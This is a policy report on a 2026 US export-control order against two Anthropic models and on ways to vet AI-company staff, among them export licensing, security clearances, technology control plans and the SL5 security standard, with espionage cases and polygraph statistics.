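Anthropic could have used its personnel records to apply the order to its own staff, but it had no reliable way to tell which of its customers were American. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic described this as the government recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

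On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the order, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. They argued that defenders needed these models and that other models had similar abilities. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption, and Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic.

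Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

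On June 26, in a second letter quoted by Axios, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign national employees and "Anthropic's foreign national employees". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he cited "significant progress" in daily talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for its releases. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls and Anthropic began to restore Fable 5, although S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal.

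| Dates in 2026 | Who needed a licence for Mythos 5 | Who needed a licence for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 26 | Every foreign person | Every foreign person |
| June 26 to 30 | Every foreign person except staff of Anthropic and the named organisations | Every foreign person |
| From June 30 | Nobody | Nobody |

The middle row is odd because, for four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the model with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for the one with more. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about the public getting around Fable 5's safeguards, but very little sense if it was worried about Anthropic's staff.

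Lutnick also exempted all the foreign staff in one sentence, without a decision about each person, and the words Axios quoted make no exception for Chinese citizens. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether individual licensing works at an AI company. It does suggest that, once the talks had gone well, Commerce was willing to let foreign staff of every nationality use the model.

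### Was the order lawful?

The government's case is weakest for ordinary users. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and someone who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the agency did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

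The department can point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If enough replies can reproduce the model's abilities, giving access to it resembles releasing the technology gradually. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the EAR do not treat a release of object code as a deemed export.

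The legal basis is much firmer for some of the staff. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to the weights is probably a release of technology, and some of Anthropic's researchers work with the weights directly. On Phillips-Robins's reading, the order might have bound those researchers without restricting the public. A court could therefore have struck down most of what made the June order notorious while leaving its restrictions on those researchers in place.

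Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet Lutnick applied it to people from everywhere. A British researcher at Anthropic would need a licence because of a risk that concerned China and Russia. The government could reply that a model can reach a hostile country through a friendly one, but Lutnick did not spell out that reasoning. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against foreign persons regardless of country.

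The 2018 act also sets out an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying emerging technologies, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the letter and that the law did not require one. Commerce made every foreign engineer at Anthropic subject to licensing without needing the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications for even a single engineer.

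### The case for licensing staff

Supporters of licensing can accept many criticisms of the June order and still defend the system, because the law already exists and companies in other industries have adapted to it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless presented the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they were written for.

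Licensing is also less crude than a ban. A ban on Chinese nationals keeps out the engineer from Ohio, but a licensing officer can see from her résumé that she has spent her life in the United States and approve her with conditions. The officer may also have intelligence about a research institute or recruiter that no company could obtain. And since the government decides, the company does not have to judge its own employee's loyalty, although how far a licence requirement protects it from a discrimination claim is a separate legal question.

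But the licensing officer reviews only people who need a licence, and the engineer born in Shanghai doesn't need one as a US citizen. Licensing can therefore make exceptions for people the nationality rule treats too harshly, but it can't catch people the rule misses. For a company worried about pressure on employees' relatives, this may be the larger problem.

### Objections

Democrats on the House committee complained most about secrecy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, said the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. A company that receives such a letter gets no hearing beforehand, and its competitors cannot tell what would lead the government to send them one. Some secrecy is defensible when officials have just learned of a dangerous flaw, since a public notice could draw attention to it. Secrecy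 is harder to justify for staff licensing, because the risk is lasting and the government has time to publish its criteria.

Allies also had reason to object. The ordinary deemed-export rule has exceptions that ease the requirements for many of their citizens, but Lutnick's worldwide requirement treated a Dutch researcher the same as a Russian one. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", Cyber Security News reported. The controls also have a commercial drawback. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop alternatives.

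Licensing delays could hurt AI companies more than the firms that have used this system for decades. A process for etching chips may stay in use for years, so a wait for one engineer's licence is tolerable. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, named two models. A hypothetical company with 200 foreign persons who needed to use them would have to file 200 applications, and a letter about the next model could require 200 more. Rozenshtein adds that in the short term such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

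The June order became a worldwide shutdown because users could not be screened. Employers in the United States can screen staff more easily, because they check every new employee's right to work and know who is on a visa, so the shutdown is a poor argument against licensing staff. Screening is much harder for a customer that builds a model into its own products. Greenberg Traurig warns that such a company has to trace every internal tool and automated agent that passes requests to the model, because a foreign employee might be using the model without knowing.

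Most of these objections concern how Commerce acted in June. A published rule that covered only model weights, exempted citizens of allied countries and set a deadline for licensing decisions would avoid many of these problems, though it would still treat people differently based on their nationality.

### The November rule on remote access

Commerce published a rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The rule took effect on November 19, and the public has 60 days to comment. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed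 country or Macau. Firms whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places also count.

The rule avoids the legal difficulty of the June letter because the licence applies to the export of the chips, so the government does not have to show that remote use is itself an export. It also applies regardless of an individual's nationality. A Chinese citizen can still train models for OpenAI in San Francisco. A data centre that rents computing to a Chinese firm's office in Singapore may have needed a licence for its chips, even if the person arranging the rental is American.

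The same rule finally deleted ECCN 4E091, the only published category made for model weights. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that once BIS knew which technical features concerned it, it could publish a control on models in 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet classified. Developers could then check a new model against the threshold before release and apply early for any licences their staff needed. BIS has also kept the option of restricting a model by private letter. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now understand that the agency can restrict who gets a model if they stay out of the voluntary process in the June executive order.

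## Requiring security clearances, as defence contractors do

Licensing doesn't cover the engineer born in Shanghai because he is a US citizen. The government's checks for a security clearance might catch him, since they apply to citizens too. The case for using clearances at AI companies is that the government already investigates everyone who works on warhead design, so if an AI model matters as much to national security, it should also investigate the people who build the model.

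### From all research staff to a few cryptographers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that the secrets of artificial general intelligence would deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. He said that thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets at the time, with almost no background checks. He thought only a government could fix this, because a company cannot vet its staff intensively or threaten them with prison for leaking.

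His list of measures included "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances". He also wanted all research staff to work in a SCIF, a space the government has accredited for its most sensitive intelligence. People without a clearance need an escort in a SCIF, so this would in effect require clearances for all research staff.

Aschenbrenner thought that probably only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one breakthrough. Under a narrower rule, a company could clear only those people and keep the details from everyone else. However, a different few dozen would need to know about the next breakthrough, and nobody can say in advance who will make it.

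*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead disputes the premise, arguing that treating AI as a matter of national defence makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. This is a serious objection to a race for superintelligence but a weaker one to vetting staff, because stolen model weights could do harm no matter who started the race.

Since then, few official proposals have gone as far. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work and more than 100 interviews, studied how the United States could secure a national project to build superintelligence. Congress has been more cautious. The Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an "AI Security Playbook", which must cover clearance decisions among other topics, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. The playbook is guidance and does not oblige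 any company to clear its staff. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly want the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, to write a security framework for sensitive AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Just Security notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers companies help with vetting.

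The NSA's own plan, which became public in December 2026, is narrower and would have more force. The agency is considering requiring clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, two anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), the alarm arose because at least three AI companies had told the government that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the NSA's request, according to Reuters' sources.

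Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A temporary lead could still be useful while banks and governments replace weak encryption. But by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and one source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

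| Proposal | Who would need a clearance |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | All research staff |
| AI Security Playbook | Nobody, unless a later programme requires it |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) | Staff at the highest of five security levels, or an equivalent check |
| NSA plan (December 2026) | People doing sensitive cryptography |

### How a person gets a clearance

Individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must first sponsor their employer for a facility clearance, like the one Anthropic received. The employer can then nominate employees whose jobs require access to classified information.

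The employee fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers against records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the employee and people who know them.

An adjudicator then decides, using the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive known as SEAD 4. Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use. Each lists facts that may disqualify an applicant and facts that may outweigh them. The adjudicator must weigh the applicant's whole life,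 good and bad, and resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security" rather than the applicant.

Even so, 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to Perry Russell-Hunter, who runs the office that hears contractors' appeals. He gave the figure at a March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security (NISPPAC, 2026).

The checks continue after approval. Investigators used to reinvestigate cleared people about every five years. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated record searches that alert security staff to anything new. DCSA stopped offering most reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 people in industry are now under continuous vetting. Contractors must still update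 their questionnaire every five years, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Foreign influence and foreign preference

Two of the guidelines matter most for staff with ties abroad. Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, adjudicators consider whether a person's contacts or property in another country could divide their loyalty or expose them to pressure. A relative abroad is a concern if contact with them creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or coercion. Adjudicators also consider whether that country is known to target Americans for their secrets.

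The engineer born in Shanghai would struggle to get a clearance. He visits his parents in China every year, so he could not describe the contact as casual and infrequent. He could argue that he has "such deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties in the United States" that he would side with it in any conflict. An adjudicator might accept this, but one who had doubts would have to refuse. In either case, an official would examine his family ties to China, which would not happen under a nationality rule.

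Foreign ties do not automatically disqualify an applicant. In a Department of Defense (2017) decision, a judge granted an applicant with ties to Afghanistan access to sensitive information, after the department had raised concerns about foreign influence.

Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers citizens who act as if they prefer another country to the United States, for example by seeking a post in a foreign government or hiding a foreign passport. Neither holding a second citizenship nor using the rights that come with it is disqualifying by itself. Using those rights could disqualify an applicant under the 2005 guidelines, and this was the one major change SEAD 4 made when it replaced them (ClearanceJobs, 2017).

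Both guidelines are more precise than any rule about passports, and some companies borrow from them for their own vetting.

### How long it takes

The latest figures for contractors show that the decision takes longer than the investigation.

| Average days | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

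ClearanceJobs warns against comparing these numbers with older ones, because DCSA used to report only the fastest 90% of cases and now averages all of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked 42 of the older timeliness statistics and found 36 inaccurate, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for recruiters. The GAO also found that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

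The clearance system could probably handle the AI companies' staff. DCSA carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). If the companies put forward 10,000 people in one year, they would add about 7% to that total. The backlog peaked at 725,000 cases in 2018 and fell to about 100,000 in January 2026. It has since grown, though official figures differ on how much. The Performance Accountability Council's main report lists 121,000 cases, while its supplemental metrics for the same quarter list more than 152,000.

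An eight-month wait would hurt a company more than the workload would hurt the government, because AI companies release new models every few months. Early approvals would help, and federal agencies already let about 80% of the people they vet start work before the final decision. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests making more use of interim clearances for AI experts. It also recommends that agencies consider fewer years of past drug use, because the current standards may deter candidates from places like Silicon Valley.

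Clearing the company takes even longer. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government reviews foreign ownership and influence as part of this, and contractors complained at the NISPPAC meeting that a single question about agreements with foreign persons takes them months to answer. An AI company with investors and customers around the world would have many such agreements to list. Contractors also said that getting secure premises approved takes 12 to 18 months, so Aschenbrenner's plan to move all research into SCIFs could not have started quickly even with the companies' full support.

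### Citizens only

In general, only US citizens can hold a clearance, so requiring one for all research staff would exclude nearly every foreign national without naming any country. Such a rule would go further than the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which did not apply to green-card holders, and much further than a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Even a British green-card holder who had lived in California for thirty years would have to become a US citizen or leave the project.

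The one narrow exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which a non-citizen can receive if a specific government contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. It never covers Top Secret information. Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, the government must be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life, and may show them only information it would release to their country.

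The last condition makes the exception practically useless to the engineer raised in Ohio. Investigators could trace her last ten years more easily than those of many citizens, since she has spent them all in the United States. But she is a Chinese citizen, and the United States does not release its military secrets to China. The exception could still help the British researcher with some Secret work.

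One of Reuters' sources said that under the NSA plan, the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions for these people or limit the research to American staff.

Supporters can answer that the government accepts the same loss of talent at its weapons laboratories. The comparison is reasonable for a small programme, where a manager can look for cleared citizens before the work begins. It is weaker for an existing company whose foreign researchers already know the secrets and would take them to their next employer.

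### What the law would have to change

Clearances control access to classified information, and most research at AI companies is not classified. Under the current executive order on classification, 13526, the government may classify only information that it owns, controls or has someone produce for it. It normally could not classify a training method that OpenAI's staff invent with OpenAI's money. Reuters could not establish how the NSA would enforce a clearance requirement, and noted that the government has rarely used such requirements to restrict theoretical science.

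A company can voluntarily bring some of its work under the clearance system by signing a classified contract. Anthropic did this to supply models for national security, but the staff who build its commercial models do not need clearances for that work. An agency can also designate a job as a "sensitive position" under SEAD 4 even if it involves no classified information, but only if the job is within the agency or supports it.

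Congress would probably have to pass a law to reach everyone else. One precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. A similar law for AI would have to define which ideas it restricts, and training methods are much harder to separate from ordinary computer science than warhead designs are from ordinary physics. It would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. The courts never fully settled whether the First Amendment allows such restrictions on nuclear secrets, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

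Nuclear law also offers a precedent that fits model weights better. The Department of Energy uses SEAD 4 to decide who may have access to special nuclear material, such as plutonium, as well as classified documents. Congress could treat the weights of the most capable models like special nuclear material and require an investigation of anyone able to copy them, while leaving papers, code and conversations unclassified.

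A law requiring clearances for AI staff would not have to exclude foreign nationals. The bar on non-citizens comes from the rules on classified information, and investigators can question a green-card holder's neighbours as easily as a citizen's. Congress could therefore require the background investigation without requiring citizenship, though investigators would still find it difficult to check years an applicant had spent in an uncooperative country.

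### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Some of the most damaging American spies were citizens with high-level clearances.

Aldrich Ames had been at the CIA for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He exposed agents whom the Soviets then executed. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and he paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning a government salary. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

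Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The bureau never gave him a polygraph, and he searched its computer files to see whether anyone suspected him.

Ana Montes was the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she joined the agency in 1985, and the checks at hiring failed to catch this. She passed a polygraph in 1994 and kept spying until the FBI arrested her in 2001. She spied out of conviction and took almost no money.

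A better system might have caught Ames and Hanssen sooner. SEAD 4 lists unexplained wealth as a warning sign, which Ames showed, and modern monitoring of computer use might have flagged Hanssen's searches. Montes is a harder case because she had neither debts nor unexplained wealth, and SEAD 4 states that "there is no positive test for allegiance".

Three cases cannot give a failure rate. Millions of people hold clearances, and very few of them are known to have spied. No one can count the people who would have spied if the government had not rejected or deterred them. The cases do show that being a citizen with a clearance does not make someone safe enough to have unmonitored access. A company that cleared its whole staff would still need to limit who can copy the model weights.

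### What polygraphs and investigations can predict

The best-known assessment of polygraphs, the National Research Council's 2003 review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, concluded that the test is not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees, mostly because so few employees are spies. The review's example assumes 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence gave good reason to expect.

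| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare most innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At an AI company with 3,000 employees, three of them spies, the first setting would flag about 480 people, almost all of them innocent, and would probably miss one of the spies. The second would probably miss at least two of the three.

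SEAD 4 partly accounts for this by forbidding officials to act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of a polygraph. Supporters of the test also argue that it leads some people to confess and deters others from applying. These benefits are plausible, but they depend on people believing that the polygraph works, and it is public knowledge that Ames passed polygraph tests while he was spying.

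Much less is known about how well background investigations predict betrayal. The people who fail them never get access, so nobody learns whether they would have abused it. The government's progress reports mainly cover speed and enrolment. Their nearest measure of detection is a count of continuous-vetting alerts that reveal something neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. That count shows that the checks find unreported facts, but not whether those facts predict spying.

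A clearance also has value that does not depend on prediction. Cleared staff must report foreign contacts and face long prison terms if they leak classified information. Aschenbrenner saw the threat of prison as one of the main things government could add. The gain for an AI company would be smaller than it sounds, because stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is already a federal crime.

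### The power to withdraw a clearance

If every researcher at an AI company needed a security clearance, the government could decide who works there by withdrawing clearances. Officials could remove a critic, or threaten a whole team, without having to prove a crime.

Recent events give grounds for this worry. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the clearances of 37 intelligence officials. According to Improve the News' *Trump Revokes Security Clearances of 37 Intelligence Officials*, Republicans said the officials had misused intelligence for political ends, while Democrats called the revocations themselves political. In January 2026 the Air Force ended hearings for people appealing against the loss of access to its most restricted programmes, according to Federal News Network (2026).

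The Pentagon cleared Anthropic when the company's limits on military use were already in place, and later punished it in a dispute over those limits. Three days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told its leaders that he might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. Anthropic won its retaliation claim in the district court, but individual researchers would find such a case harder to win because courts rarely question the denial of a clearance.

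Defenders of clearances can point to the protections that contractors' staff have had for 65 years. An employee who faces a denial receives written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Lawyers at the appeals office check these reasons before they are sent. Russell-Hunter told NISPPAC that the lawyers had reviewed 1,024 such statements in the past year and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong. The office is independent of the investigators, but it reports to the general counsel of the Department of War, which Anthropic sued.

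The government also already has considerable power over AI companies, with fewer protections. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, and that the arrangement is "like a secret regulatory regime". Published rules with a right to a hearing would be better, provided they replaced the secret powers rather than adding to them.

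The danger of the power to revoke clearances depends largely on how many jobs require one. If a company required clearances only for the few dozen people who can copy its weights, a researcher who lost one could move to other work there. Under Aschenbrenner's version, every research job would require a clearance, so the researcher could not continue doing research at the company.

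## Vetting each person by access and ties

A company can ask its staff many of the questions a clearance investigator would ask, without giving the government the power to remove employees. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed such a system in Just Security in July 2026, soon after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. They want every frontier AI company whose foreign staff might see controlled information to have a technology control plan, and to vet each person in proportion to what that person could take. The company would decide most cases on an employee's contacts and conduct, but nationality would still matter where export law requires a licence.

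The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, takes a similar position on universities. It wants openness to stay the default, with tighter controls in clearly defined areas where research has military uses.

### What a technology control plan contains

According to Khawam and Schnabel, BIS guidance on these written access procedures lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

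Suppose the engineer raised in Ohio, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, joins a company with such a plan. Management commitment means a senior executive is responsible for the plan, so her team leader can't waive it to meet a deadline. Physical security keeps her out of rooms where colleagues handle controlled material, and information security keeps her out of controlled files and systems. Personnel screening helps the company decide which of these limits she needs. Training matters as much for her colleagues as for her, because one of them could make a deemed export by explaining a controlled technique to her over lunch. Self-evaluation means the company checks from time to time whether people followed the plan.

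Information security has to change the most at an AI company. A chip maker can log who opened which file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want companies to log what staff type into internal models and what the models answer. These logs would deter misuse, help detect violations, and give the company a record if it reports its own breach to the government. They would also collect the most dangerous answers in one place, so the company would have to guard the logs about as carefully as the model.

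### Who gets which check

The proposal has three depths of checking, and the employee's access determines which one applies.

| What the employee can do | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people and organisations |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for weapons and hacking abilities | Continuing travel, business, official and personal ties to certain countries |
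| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | All of this in more depth, with a detailed questionnaire, the factors in the government's clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

Searching the lists is cheap, but it finds only people the government has already chosen to name. The deepest check is expensive and intrusive, but tolerable if it applies to a few dozen people.

Federal agencies already grade jobs in a similar way. Under eCFR's *§ 1400.201 Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, agency heads place each national security position at one of three levels, according to how much damage its holder could do. A company that adopts this system has to work out what each job gives access to before it vets anyone. That step alone may show that too many people can copy the weights.

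Khawam and Schnabel may be too optimistic in expecting most employees to need only the lightest check. Read literally, their proposal could extend the contacts review to most of the technical staff, because an engineer who writes code with an unreleased model every day is querying it just as a weapons tester does. A company could avoid this by giving ordinary engineers an internal version with safeguards on and keeping the unrestricted version for the testers.

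A technology control plan can also miss US citizens with close ties abroad, because its legal purpose is to manage releases to foreign persons. The engineer born in Shanghai is a US citizen, so a company that wrote its plan only to satisfy export law would have no reason to ask about his parents, although he is the one with close family in China. To learn about them, the company would have to apply the same checks to everyone in the same job.

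### ITAR section 126.18

The contacts review comes from section 126.18 of ITAR, the State Department's rules on arms exports. The department wrote that section for employers abroad, so it does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic staff in California, but Khawam and Schnabel borrow its method.

Suppose a British aerospace firm has permission to receive American technical data on a jet engine, and one of its engineers is a citizen of a third country. Under the old policy, the firm needed separate American approval for that engineer. The State Department changed the policy in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) notice. According to the notice, 32 parties commented on the proposal, and the great majority were unhappy with the old rule because of the paperwork and because it conflicted with human-rights laws in other countries.

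eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* now gives the firm two ways to let the engineer see unclassified data. The British government can grant the engineer a security clearance, or the firm can screen the engineer itself and obtain a signed non-disclosure agreement. If it does its own screening, it must look for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, which include:

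- regular travel there
- recent or continuing contact with agents, brokers or nationals of the country
- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payment from it

Any other act that suggests a risk of diversion counts too. The firm must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

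One commenter wanted to keep the old standard of nationality or birthplace, and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia. The State Department answered that the new rule would not have affected their cases because all three were naturalised US citizens, and that all three would have failed the contacts test. This is a good reason to ask citizens about their contacts, but weak evidence that screening forms would have identified these men. The department knew about their contacts because investigators had uncovered them, whereas an employer would have had to rely largely on what the men disclosed.

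### The SL5 standard

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommended that companies authorise fewer people to access the weights and set up insider-threat programmes. It also defined Security Level 5 (SL5) as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national programme to reach that level, which would include personnel security.

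The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but says they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

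The draft gives every position in the company a sensitivity level from 1 to 5. The obligations build up with access.

| Level | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also notifying the company of travel, and acting jointly with a colleague on critical operations |
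| 5 | Also special rules for custodians of weights, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a background questionnaire modelled on the government's clearance form. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and sooner if the person moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring finds a warning sign. This is much more frequent than the government's old practice of reinvestigating every five years.

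Under the draft, ordinary staff would face more vetting than Khawam and Schnabel propose, since even a receptionist would fill in the questionnaire. The draft also closes the gap in the control plan, because the level of vetting depends on the job and applies equally to citizens and visa holders. It also covers more than foreign ties. A list of foreign contacts would not reveal an American engineer who feels cheated out of a promotion, yet the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes federal security guidance that disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime.

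Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, but an employer can usually do little more than dismiss someone who lies on a private questionnaire. A company also has no right to see intelligence files or many foreign records. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority to vet people well enough. In the meantime, the standard also relies on its two-person rules, which require at least one custodian at level 5 to take part in any joint authorisation of work on the weights.

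The draft leaves open how to screen non-citizens and people in overseas offices to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring the task force wants is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Both questions are especially relevant to foreign staff. Some non-citizens are much harder to screen than others. The engineer raised in Ohio has an American school record, landlords and references. A researcher who arrived from Shanghai last year has almost none of these, and a company that phones a former employer in China may not get a frank answer.

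### What the government has offered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directed the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint security tests and "assisting with personnel vetting". Agencies could therefore comply by setting up partnerships that don't cover vetting, and companies can decline to take part at all.

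The 120 days ended on October 3. The next day President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). As of early December, neither the government nor the companies appear to have announced a working arrangement for vetting staff.

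Such a vetting scheme may exist out of public view. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA already has a key role in a voluntary programme for testing models, and that its deputy director did not say which companies take part.

It is also uncertain how much the agencies could help. Former officials told a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). AI companies would ask these same agencies for advice about their employees. Better intelligence would help the companies, but even if assistance is promised, the agencies would still need analysts to provide it.

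Some departments are turning to AI for this work. The Transportation Department uses it to look for links between research grant applicants and foreign adversaries (Graham, 2026, *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*). The Pentagon plans to use AI to vet the professors it funds for ties to China, after a watchdog criticised it for having too few staff. Experts warn that the software's errors about research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgement (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). An AI company would face the same problem if it automated its contacts reviews, because co-authoring a paper with someone in Beijing is normal for many researchers but a warning sign in a few cases.

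### What the companies do now

Some companies have acted without waiting for the government. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that firms including Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of fears about Chinese espionage.

They have since hired many specialists. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data.

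| Counterintelligence hires | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for people with the right experience exceeds supply. OpenAI also added Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed a former deputy director of the CIA to its national security advisory council in 2025.

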